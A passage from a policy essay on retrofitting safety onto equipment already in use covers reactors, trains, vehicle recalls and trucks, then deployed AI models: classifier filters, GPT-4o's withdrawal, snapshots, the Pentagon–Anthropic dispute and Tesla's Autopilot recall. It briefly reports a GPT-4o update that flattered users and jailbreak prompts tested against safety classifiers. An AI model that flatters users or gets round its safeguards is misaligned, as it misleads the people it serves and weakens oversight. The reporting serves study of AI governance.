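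Both outcomes depended heavily on which test the NRC applied. It had to put a dollar value on the safety gained from the filters, but not from the pumps. The commissioners have wide freedom to decide what adequate protection includes, so the rule constrains them less than its wording suggests.

### Changes to the rule in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to revise all its regulations. The revisions were to include "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction has begun. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would apply higher thresholds to certain reactors during both construction and operation. According to POWER Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC could no longer change an approved design merely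 to make reactors more alike. This would affect few reactors now running, since most have an older type of license.

A second proposal, from September, would also change how the NRC sets new requirements for existing plants (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The final version was due in March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026). The NRC had already decided in January 2026 that the backfit rule also protects commercial nuclear facilities that do not generate power, such as SHINE, which makes medical isotopes (PolicyRisk, *NRC Targets Commercial Nukes for Safety Rule Tweaks*, 2026).

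The July proposal would also let the NRC renew a reactor's license for 40 years instead of 20. By the same calculation as for the valve, a longer life makes more retrofits worthwhile, so the NRC would have reason to reconsider some that it has rejected. In a September letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, senators counted 27 separate NRC rulemakings and questioned whether the agency had adequately studied their combined effect on safety.

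### Japan's reactors had to qualify again

Before 2011, Japanese regulators had no clear power to apply new standards to old reactors. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the regulators and Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, had known since 2006 that a large tsunami could knock out all power at the plant. The commission found that TEPCO had resisted stricter rules partly because it feared they would interrupt its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

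After the accident, Japan created a new regulator and gave it the power to order retrofits. In 2013 the regulator set stricter standards for earthquakes, tsunamis, fires and loss of power, and applied them to every existing reactor. All of Japan's reactors went offline after the accident or at their next maintenance shutdown, and operators had to show that a reactor met the new standards before they could restart it.

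Japan had 54 reactors at the time of the accident, and 33 are still operable, according to the American Nuclear Society's *New PM, restarts, ongoing cleanup on 15th anniversary of Fukushima accident* (2026). The World Nuclear Association's *Japan* reports that 15 had restarted by July 2026 and another ten had applied. Two of those applications have since lapsed:

| Status in October 2026 | Reactors |
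|---|---|
| Restarted | 15 |
| Applied but not restarted | 8 |
| Operable, with no current application | 10 |
| Retired since the accident | 21 |

Ten of the retired reactors stood at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants. Most of the others were small and old, and their owners decided the retrofits would cost too much. But age alone did not force a reactor to close. Six of the restarted reactors opened more than 40 years ago, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group.

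Some sites could not meet the standards. In 2024 the regulator concluded that the Tsuruga 2 reactor did not comply because an active fault runs beneath it. The owner of Tokai 2 suspended work in October 2023 after finding gaps around the steel reinforcement of the plant's new seawall, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*.

The two lapsed applications were for the Hamaoka plant, where Chubu Electric had built a 22-meter seawall. In January 2026 it emerged that the company had falsified earthquake-resistance data, and in July the regulator announced that the company had also tried to hide data from investigators. Its president and chairman resigned in September, and the company withdrew its applications (*Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026)). Regulators everywhere depend on owners for much of their information about old plants, and an owner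 with an idle reactor has a strong reason to make the evidence look better than it is.

Japan's nuclear regulator gave each plant five years to build an emergency control center that could survive a terrorist attack, and it enforced the deadline. When owners asked for more time in 2019, it refused. The Sendai 1 reactor, the first to restart under the new standards, had to shut down in March 2020 until its center was ready. TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 reactor also missed its deadline, and the company does not expect to restart it until 2029 or 2030, according to the US Energy Information Administration (2026).

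### Was the lost power worth it?

In 2025 Japan's reactors produced 101 terawatt-hours of electricity, according to Power Technology's *Japan’s nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026). That was roughly a third of their output before the accident. Utilities replaced much of the lost power with imported gas, coal and oil. The government estimated the extra cost at ¥3.6 trillion in fiscal 2013 alone.

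In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that Japan's shutdown of its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the cities they studied, because higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less. Radiation from the accident is likely to cause fewer deaths.

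Defenders of the shutdown can reply that the accident forced more than 150,000 people from their homes and will cost over ¥20 trillion in compensation and cleanup. Another accident in a country with so many earthquakes might have ended nuclear power there permanently. But nobody knows how likely a second accident was, or how much the retrofits reduced that risk.

The deaths that Neidell and colleagues estimated count more against shutting reactors down than against retrofitting them. Japan could have let the reactors at safer sites run while their owners made the changes, as the United States did. Japan would have kept more of its nuclear power but accepted more risk. Owners would also have had less reason to hurry, since they would not have been losing income from idle reactors. An American owner who is slow to buy pumps loses nothing unless the NRC acts.

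The new standards caused only part of the delay. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 passed its main safety review in 2017 but did not restart until January 2026, because TEPCO had failed to guard the plant properly and then needed the local governor's consent.

### Do disasters produce retrofits?

Political scientists have studied accidents as openings for new policy since at least John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon argued that laws pass during brief "policy windows," when a problem, a ready-made solution and a favorable political mood come together. An accident can draw attention to the problem, but somebody must already have worked out the solution. Positive train control (PTC) fits this account well, since the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had promoted it for decades and the bills were nearly finished.

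Thomas Birkland tested a similar idea in *After Disaster* (1997), which compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that disasters changed policy more when organized groups were ready to use them. Scientists and engineers pressed for better protection after earthquakes, but no comparable group did so after hurricanes. Anyone who plans to wait for an accident before regulating AI or anything else still has to prepare the rule in advance.

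Even a terrible accident may not lead to a retrofit, and some retrofits stall after the government has ordered them:

| Disaster | Possible retrofit | Outcome in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Design reactors to withstand an airliner | Required only for new designs, in 2009 |
| Chatsworth, 2008 | PTC | Law in five weeks, completion in 12 years |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Portable pumps and generators | Order in one year, mostly complete in five |
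| Fukushima, 2011 | Filters on vents | Rejected in 2015 |
| Lac-Mégantic, 2013 | Electronic brakes on oil trains | Ordered in 2015, repealed in 2018 |

After September 11, owners of existing reactors had to prepare for large fires and explosions, but they did not have to rebuild the reactors to withstand an aircraft impact. In December 2025 the NRC proposed letting even the aircraft-impact rule for new designs expire, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*.

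Public attention helps pass a mandate, but it usually fades long before owners finish the work. Congress extended the railways' deadline seven years after Chatsworth, when it worried more about their threat to stop service than about another crash. The requirement for portable pumps was easier to meet because reactor owners could buy them before attention faded. In Japan, public distrust of nuclear power lasted much longer, and reactors could not run until they complied.

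Critics object that rules written after a disaster target the last accident. Positive train control would have prevented the Chatsworth collision, but the same $10 billion might have saved many more lives if spent on level crossings. This criticism applies less to portable pumps, because they can cool a reactor whether a flood, a fire or an attack has disabled the permanent ones.

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made a related argument about financial crises in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). She wrote that legislators under pressure to act know little about what went wrong and adopt whatever proposals are available, including bad ones. She recommended that such laws expire unless Congress reviews and renews them.

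Owners have a reason to delay a retrofit if the rule requiring it might be reviewed. In Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, a runaway oil train derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people. American regulators then required electronic brakes on certain oil trains from 2021, but Congress ordered a new study of the costs and benefits. The Department of Transportation repealed the rule in 2018, and railways that had put off buying the brakes never had to pay for them.

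## What predicted whether a retrofit succeeded?

A retrofit rule succeeds fully if owners make the change roughly on time, the change reduces the harm, and the rule survives politically. A rule can achieve some of these results without the others. For example, American shops replaced most of their payment terminals, but by 2021 counterfeit fraud on the Visa and Mastercard group of debit networks had returned to its old level.

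The table compares eleven retrofits on these four results, then on nine possible predictors. The most successful retrofits are on the left. "Unclear" often means the harm is too rare to measure, as with reactor meltdowns. A "checkpoint" is a point where someone can stop owners from using old equipment or charge them for using it, and "unused" means officials had a checkpoint but chose not to do either.

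| | Coal plants, 1990 | Trucks, 2008 | US reactor pumps | Trains | Shop terminals | Japan's reactors | Huawei removal, US | Bank data | Phone switches | Honolulu towers | Used cars, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change made | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly | unclear | no | no |
| On time | yes | partly | yes | no | partly | partly | no | no | no | no | no |
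| Harm reduced | yes | yes | unclear | unclear | partly | unclear | unclear | unclear | unclear | no | no |
| Rule survived | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Who paid | owners | owners | owners | owners | owners | owners | government | owners | government | owners | owners |
| Number of owners | few | many | few | few | many | few | few | few | unclear | many | many |
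| Checkpoint | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | no | unused | no | no | unused |
| Device proven | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | partly | yes | no | no | yes | partly |
| Cost relative to unit's value | high | high | low | unclear | high | high | high | high | unclear | low | varied |
| Replaced soon anyway | no | partly | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Compliers gained a stake | yes | yes | no | no | partly | no | no | no | no | no | no |
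| Safety benefit disputed | no | no | no | no | no | partly | no | no | yes | no | partly |
| Disaster came first | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

Successful retrofits were most closely associated with checkpoints, followed by proven devices and then by a stake for owners who complied. Repeal was rare. Most of the unsuccessful rules stayed in force while their deadlines were missed or moved.

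### How much can eleven cases show?

Even if each of the nine predictors were a yes or no, they could combine in 512 ways, and eleven cases can cover at most eleven of those. Some predictors also tend to occur together. American reactor owners were few, had a powerful regulator, could buy proven pumps cheaply and had just seen the Fukushima accident, so nobody can say which of these mattered most.

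Famous retrofits are also easier to study, because lawsuits and audits leave records, while an owner who just installs the equipment may leave almost none. The table also omits rules that never led to a retrofit, such as the requirement for electronic brakes on oil trains, which the government issued and then repealed.

Hindsight affects the scores too. In 1963, a Californian might have called the crankcase device proven, because carmakers were already fitting it to new cars. It is scored "partly" because drivers later had trouble with it. The ranking is therefore a judgment, and it deserves more confidence where larger samples support it.

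### Vehicle recalls

Car recalls provide a much larger sample, and most of them are little known. The manufacturer pays for the repair, but American law does not require private owners to have it done. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers 3,297 recalls from 2010 to 2022, involving 336 million cars and light trucks. Owners had 61 percent of the major manufacturers' recalled vehicles repaired by the fifth quarter of the recall.

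NHTSA tested 13 possible predictors of that percentage. The best three were the age of the vehicles, the manufacturer, and the delay before a repair was available. The number of vehicles was less useful, as were words such as "death" or "fire" in the risk description. Such words are a poor measure of danger, though. For example, a recall for a misprinted tire-pressure label may mention a "crash" because overinflated tires can burst.

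The results by age are odd:

| Age of the oldest vehicle in the recall | Share repaired, recalls of 2018–2022 |
|---|---|
| 0–3 years | 84.1% |
| 4–9 years | 34.2% |
| 10 years or more | 62.6% |

Owners of ten-year-old cars are unlikely to be more diligent than owners of five-year-old ones. Manufacturers report only a total for each recall, so NHTSA has to classify each recall by its oldest vehicle, and a recall in the bottom row may consist mainly of newer cars. The high rate for newer vehicles is more reliable because those recalls included no old vehicles.

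A regulator who waits for an installed base to age may find it harder to reach the owners, as well as harder to justify the expense. New cars go back to the dealer for servicing, and the dealer knows who owns them, but old cars are resold. In older recalls, up to 30 percent of the unrepaired vehicles have a new owner or address each year, according to NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026). Their owners also tend to have lower incomes.

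The evidence on types of owner is thinner because NHTSA does not collect data on them. Federal law bars rental companies from renting out cars with open (unrepaired) recalls, but no such federal ban applies to ride-hailing drivers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) estimated that one in six ride-hailing vehicles had at least one open recall. In 2018, one manufacturer and an auction house got about 90 percent of the cars with open recalls repaired. Cars at auction are already in a known place, and nobody needs them to get to work.

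### A checkpoint that officials will use

California's truck rule is the best evidence that checkpoints help retrofits succeed. Compliance jumped when the state began blocking the registration of noncompliant trucks, but it barely rose among the out-of-state trucks that the block did not cover.

The recall of Takata airbags, which could explode and spray metal into the car, allows a similar comparison between countries. American manufacturers contacted owners at least monthly and offered help such as free towing, loaner cars and repairs at home. These efforts brought the completion rate to almost 80 percent, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2024). Australian states refused to register cars with the old airbags, and the country reported 99.9 percent completion in 2021.

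The 3.06 million vehicles that Australia counted as complete include 312,000 that officials "deemed" complete, for example because they were stolen, written off or long unregistered, according to *Car manufacturers complete 99.9 per cent of Takata airbag recall*, an announcement by the ACCC, Australia's consumer regulator. The other 90 percent, about 2.75 million vehicles, had the repair. But NHTSA also adjusts its figure, leaving out stolen, scrapped and exported vehicles, so the gap between the countries is probably real. The registration ban may not explain all of it, because the two recalls differed in other ways.

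A checkpoint such as vehicle registration is most useful when only a minority of owners are still out of compliance and other people can do without their equipment for a while. In 1965 California could have refused to register cars without crankcase devices, but it gave up before trying. Federal law would have stopped trains without positive train control in 2016, but Congress postponed the deadline. Japan kept its reactors shut until they met the new standards, but it had to replace much of the lost electricity by burning imported fuel.

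Registration bans can also be unfair. NHTSA warns that a ban on registering cars with open recalls would most hurt people who have old cars and few other ways to travel. A 2015 federal bill would have required owners to complete recall repairs before renewing their registration, but Congress did not pass it. California already refuses to renew a registration if the owner has ignored an emissions recall.

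### A device that already works

American reactor owners could buy the pumps and generators they needed, and most finished within five years, whereas banks had no standard product to buy and most missed their deadline by years.

Recalls show a similar pattern. Owners get about 80 percent of recalled vehicles repaired when the manufacturer offers a repair within 60 days of reporting the defect, but about 50 percent when the repair takes a year to become available. NHTSA suggests that owners lose patience or interest, though it cannot tell how much of the difference the delay itself causes. Late repairs may also be more difficult, or may involve older cars, as many Takata repairs did.

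Honolulu's towers are the main exception. Engineers have understood sprinklers for generations, and few critics deny that they put out fires. Yet six years after the city passed its law, most of the towers lacked an acceptable level of fire safety. Even when a device is proven, owners may have other reasons to delay.

### A stake for those who comply

Some rules lead owners who have complied to defend them. The clearest example is John R. Lawson Rock & Oil, a trucking company that sued to hold its competitors to California's deadlines.

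In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms for years after Congress passed them. He argued that a reform is more likely to last if it changes the institutions its opponents relied on and leads people to make investments that depend on it. Airline deregulation lasted partly because Congress abolished the agency that had controlled fares, and airlines reorganized their businesses around the new freedom. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes, but few groups had a strong reason to defend the simpler tax code, and later Congresses opened new ones.

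*Transition Policy in Environmental Law* (Huber, 2011) compares truck emissions with pesticides. In 1972 Congress told the EPA to review at least 30,000 pesticides already on the market against a new environmental standard by October 1976. The EPA asked for 100 more technicians and got money for 15 to 20. Most of the old products were still waiting for a full assessment 15 years later, while new ones had to pass increasingly strict tests.

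Congress broke the deadlock in 1988, when the large chemical manufacturers accepted much higher fees to pay for the reviews. They wanted to restore public confidence in their products and avoid differing state rules. The fees gave them an advantage over the many small firms that mixed their ingredients into finished products and could less easily afford to pay. By the time the EPA completed the reviews, after 2000, the rule had helped large firms and hurt small ones, a common result when a rule has this kind of support.

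The reactor pumps do not fit this explanation well. Most owners bought them on time, although none stood to lose much if a competitor failed to. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could enforce its order without allies in the industry. It matters more that companies that comply have a stake in whether competitors do too when a rule takes effect over many years and legislators or courts can reopen it, as with the trucks.

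An exemption can instead give owners a stake in keeping their old equipment. *Grandfathering* (Damon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed research in law, economics and political science on subjects ranging from shared natural resources to climate negotiations. It found that favoring existing users removes their incentive to act before a rule arrives, but can be the only way to get them to negotiate. The free sulfur allowances of 1990 reconciled these findings fairly well, because utilities received them for past operations but could profit from them by polluting less.

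### Who can bear the cost?

Huber thinks the most important question is whether owners can absorb the cost of a rule or pass it on. Large pesticide manufacturers could, but many truckers could not. The trucking industry had so many small firms and such thin profits that a retrofit might have put a large share of them out of business. Huber found no sign in the public record that Congress or federal regulators had even debated regulating trucks already in use. Politicians avoided the measure because it might eliminate so many jobs, not because owners had lobbied against it.

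California's truck rule is the hardest case for this argument. Huber, writing while the rule was new, called it perhaps "the exception that proves the rule" and expected more attempts to repeal it. Yet nearly all the state's trucks eventually complied. Profits don't explain this, but the years owners had to save for a newer truck probably explain much of it.

Both government-funded retrofits in the table ran late. The FBI and the telephone carriers argued over what the money should buy, and Congress at first gave the Huawei program too little. These were difficult projects, so the comparison does not prove that public money slows a retrofit, but the pesticide law shows how it can. If the EPA banned a pesticide, it had to compensate the holders of unsold stock out of its own operating budget, which gave it a reason not to ban popular products. By 1980 it had paid such claims for only one round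 of bans.

Recalls also show that owners may skip a retrofit even when it is free. About 40 percent of owners in a 2018 survey gave inconvenience as their main reason for ignoring a recall. They might have to miss work, find childcare or drive a long way to a dealer. Sending a mechanic to the owner's home raised completion rates significantly.

The owner's income and access to credit predict resistance better than the price of a retrofit relative to the value of the equipment. Shops and truckers often had to replace the whole unit, and they did so. Sprinklers cost a small fraction of what an apartment is worth, but most Honolulu owners did not install them. A retired owner cannot easily use the value of an apartment to pay for sprinklers.

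### How soon would owners replace it anyway?

Fast replacement of old equipment can make a rule easier to meet, as in California, where most truck owners complied by buying a newer truck. But it also weakens the case for a retrofit. By 1974, 19 American regions planned to make owners retrofit as many as 20 million used cars. The plans were dead by early 1977, according to Huber, and cleaner new cars were making the retrofits less worthwhile every year.

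Stavins points out that exempting old units is especially troublesome for power plants and buildings because they wear out so slowly. The 1990 sulfur program nevertheless worked on boilers that could last for decades. Slow replacement makes a retrofit more valuable, though it also gives owners more to protect.

The rule itself also affects how long old equipment lasts. *Vintage differentiated regulations and plant survival* (Coysh, Johnstone and colleagues, 2020) compared limits on nitrogen and sulfur oxides for old and new coal plants. The working-paper version covers generating units in 31 countries between 1962 and 2012. The researchers used survival analysis, which estimates how likely a unit is to close in a given year if it has lasted that long. According to a summary by Bialek and colleagues, units retired significantly later where the limits for old and new plants differed more.

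Countries differ in many ways besides their pollution rules, so this is weaker evidence of cause than the detailed study of American boilers, but it does show that the pattern is not unique to the Clean Air Act. Within the United States, Bialek and colleagues found in a 2022 working paper that the federal exemption distorted owners' decisions less in states with strict sulfur rules of their own. Narrowing the gap between the rules for old and new units may therefore speed up replacement even if nobody orders a retrofit.

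Market conditions can matter more than the rules. Linn and McCormack (2019), in *The roles of energy markets and environmental regulation*, modeled the electricity system of the eastern United States from 2005 to 2015. They attributed nearly all the decline in coal plants' profits, and the retirements that followed, to electricity consumption and natural gas prices. They found that environmental rules had little effect on the closures. A regulator who counts every retired plant as a success for the rules may therefore be crediting them with closures that market conditions caused.

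The type of owner also mattered. *The Effects of Ownership Structure on Coal Plant Retirements in the U.S.* (Trachtman and Alder, 2024) found that investor-owned and publicly owned utilities retired less of their coal generation between 2002 and 2022, and did so later, than another group of owners. One likely reason is that utilities can often recover a plant's costs from their customers. This complicates Huber's argument, because an owner who can pass on the cost of a retrofit can also pass on the cost of keeping an old plant open.

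### Weaker predictors

The number of owners did little to predict whether a retrofit succeeded. About 30 large banks missed their supervisors' deadline, while millions of shops replaced their terminals. A small group is easier to inspect but can be harder to punish if the public depends on its services, as with the railways in 2015.

The table makes it hard to judge how disputes over whether a measure makes people safer affect a retrofit's success, because the most serious disputes tend to stop a retrofit before it begins. The government abandoned the Clipper chip, and Apple withdrew a feature in Britain instead of building a way into it. The telephone switches are the only case in the table with a serious dispute of this kind, and that retrofit also involved an unproven design and an argument over payment.

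Disasters often helped get a rule passed but rarely ensured that it was carried out. Huber notes that two of the harshest American environmental laws followed disasters. Congress made companies pay to clean up old toxic waste after the discovery of chemicals at Love Canal in New York State, and it forced single-hull oil tankers into early retirement after the Exxon Valdez spill. But of the five retrofits in the table that followed a disaster, only the reactor pumps were both complete and on time. The two most successful retrofits, at coal plants and on trucks, did not follow a disaster. Air pollution harmed people every year, and in both cases the government had a way to hold owners to the rule long after it passed.

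## Can an AI system already in use be made safer?

California could enforce its truck rule because owners had to renew their registration with the state every year. Some AI systems have a similar checkpoint and others have none, depending mostly on how their developers released them.

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's computers, so the provider can filter it, refuse it or send it to a different model. Copies of an open-weight model are on machines worldwide, and nobody has a list of them. Companies also build models into products and business processes, such as a car's driver assistance or an insurer's software for sorting claims. The developer may have a safer version ready, but those companies have to adopt it and check that the rest of the product or process still works.

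One model can belong to more than one of these groups. OpenAI offered GPT-4o in its chatbot, ChatGPT, and other companies built the model into their software. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 but let those companies keep using it.

### What can a provider change after release?

The quickest changes don't alter the model. A provider can add a filter, usually a smaller model that checks what users type and what the main model writes, and stops dangerous exchanges. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested filters meant to block help with weapons, including chemical weapons. The researchers tried 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to get around the model's safeguards. The filters cut the share of these prompts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations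 and raised the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

A later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), ran a simple check on every exchange and a more computationally demanding one only on suspicious exchanges. That brought the extra computing down to about 1 percent, and the filters refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. These are a developer's tests of its own product on a narrow range of topics. Still, a forecast based on the 2025 figures would have greatly overestimated how much computing such filters needed a year later.

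A provider can also redirect conversations or limit access. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that its system could move sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model partway through, whichever model the user had picked (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) reports that by January 2026 it had software in most of its markets that predicted which users were under 18.

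Further training is riskier, because it alters the model's parameters and may change behavior that nobody meant to touch. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Tests before release had looked good, but OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that some testers had thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. On Sunday night it changed the instructions that the model received with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

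That is far faster than retrofitting trucks or installing sprinklers in existing buildings, but the same speed had let OpenAI send a faulty update to all its users at once.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-4o had been the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the old model for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying customers.

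*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from nine days in August that used a hashtag protesting the removal of GPT-4o. About 27 percent expressed an attachment to the model, for instance as a friend, and 13 percent described relying on it for work. One user who ran a creative business called its removal without notice "a huge blow." Posts that accused OpenAI of taking away people's choice were more likely to discuss users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why the protesters were angry but not how many users agreed.

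OpenAI presented GPT-5 mainly as a better product, but the change also had a safety side. According to Wu, the company listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Some of the people most upset by GPT-4o's withdrawal may have been those it was meant to help. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. That would be a new kind of incumbent resistance, because the product itself would help create it.

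On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. If the figure includes free accounts, which could not choose GPT-4o, the share among paying customers was higher. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained about the short notice, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal.

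The delay probably made the second attempt easier. OpenAI had spent the six months making its newer models warmer and giving users more choice of tone. Most users had switched to those models, leaving few holdouts, as with California's truck owners by 2020.

Some users refused to switch even then. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published days before the withdrawal, described people making their own substitutes. OpenAI can filter a substitute that still runs on its computers, but if someone builds one from an open-weight model, the withdrawal has moved that person beyond OpenAI's reach.

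### Businesses that need the model to stay the same

An update that most people would consider harmless may hurt a company that builds software around a model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave GPT-4 the same 50 programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52 percent to 10 percent, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The code may have been just as good, but software that ran it automatically would have stopped working.

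Providers therefore offer developers snapshots, which are versions of a model whose parameters do not change. OpenAI's newest snapshot of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. OpenAI also offered developers a version that it kept updating to match ChatGPT. It withdrew that version on February 17, 2026, but customers who had chosen the snapshot kept it. Wu notes that OpenAI never issued a snapshot of the withdrawn version.

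A snapshot, a fixed version of a model, is a form of grandfathering by contract. Later safety training does not change it, although the provider can still filter its inputs and outputs. The exemption ends when the provider retires the snapshot, and the customer needs to have tested a replacement by then. OpenAI also lets business and university customers turn on some older models in ChatGPT for "a limited transition period," according to *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

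Businesses have good reason to want versions of AI models that don't change, just as banks have good reason to leave old software alone. An insurer that has checked a model on 5,000 old claims knows roughly how often it makes mistakes. After an update, the insurer has to check again, and until it does, it knows less about the supposedly safer model than about the old one.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

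The most serious dispute over who controls a deployed model has been between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." In February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept all lawful uses, and it refused. On March 3, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. The department ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

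Anthropic sued. At a hearing in May, its lawyer argued that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the supply chain risk designation 2–1, saying the department had "ample support" for its view that continued use of Claude was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument about Anthropic's ability to influence its models. The court treated that ability as a security risk in itself.

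The D.C. Circuit's ruling may not last. In August, a judge in California had blocked a parallel designation under a different law, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch.

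Whatever happens to the designation, the argument about influence applies to any AI supplier. A company that can update a model to make it safer could also update it to refuse an order, perhaps in the middle of a military operation. An army has good reason to worry about that, even if the supplier would never do it. The army could run a copy that the supplier cannot change, but then the supplier cannot repair it either. If the model has a dangerous flaw, somebody has to persuade the customer to install a new version.

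Apple objected to a master key for encrypted data out of a similar fear that the wrong person would use it. In Apple's case, the government wanted the company to have more power over a product already in use, while in this case a different government wanted a supplier to have less.

### Tesla's recall by software update

Cars have a longer record of remote safety fixes than AI models do. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in the United States because their Autopilot system did too little to stop drivers from misusing it. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. The recall covered every vehicle with the steering feature, including some built in 2012.

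NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of these crashes, and in 59 of those an attentive driver would have seen it for at least five seconds. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) calls Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a permissive system with weak checks on the driver's attention.

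Tesla did not accept this analysis but agreed to a recall. It sent the cars an update with more prominent warnings, extra checks on the driver and a suspension from the steering feature for repeated inattention. Almost nobody had to visit a garage, and the update spread very quickly:

| | Vehicles updated | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 1,821,966 | 90% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 1,998,849 | 98% |
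| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2,007,492 | 99% |

These figures come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls by the major manufacturers reached only 61 percent by their fifth quarter. Yet 28 months passed between the start of NHTSA's investigation and Tesla's recall, so the quick update came after a long argument about whether the cars needed one.

In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall update worked. The agency knew of 20 crashes involving updated cars (NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024)). Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. In NHTSA's tests with the camera covered, the update did not change how warnings to the driver began (PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024)). Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated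 vehicles, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy to see what they could get away with."

Twenty crashes among two million cars do not prove that the update failed, since some drivers would crash even with a good one. A more serious problem is that part of the remedy was optional, so a car could count as repaired in the recall figures while its driver had that part turned off.

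Tesla stopped including Autopilot with new cars in January 2026, but cars already on the road kept it. Two months later, NHTSA moved its investigation of Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system to the stage that often precedes a recall. The investigation covered 3.2 million vehicles. The agency was concerned that the system did not detect when glare or fog obscured its cameras' view. Tesla had developed an update, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. Tesla thought the update "may have affected" only three of nine crashes, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

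The robotaxi company Waymo has had similar trouble. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining Waymo's software fix for school bus violations because most of the incidents had happened after the company finished installing it, CBT News reported. Other remote repairs have satisfied NHTSA, which closed an investigation into Tesla's power steering in June 2026 after the company fixed the problem with a software update, according to Quartz (2026).

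The power steering repair was easier to judge because the steering either became too heavy or didn't. An Autopilot update had to change how attentive drivers were, and a Waymo update had to work safely near buses and children. Most safety changes to AI models are more like the Autopilot and Waymo updates, because they concern how a system behaves with unpredictable people. A provider can report that every user has the new version, as Tesla nearly could, without knowing how much safer that version is.

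### Copies that nobody can recall

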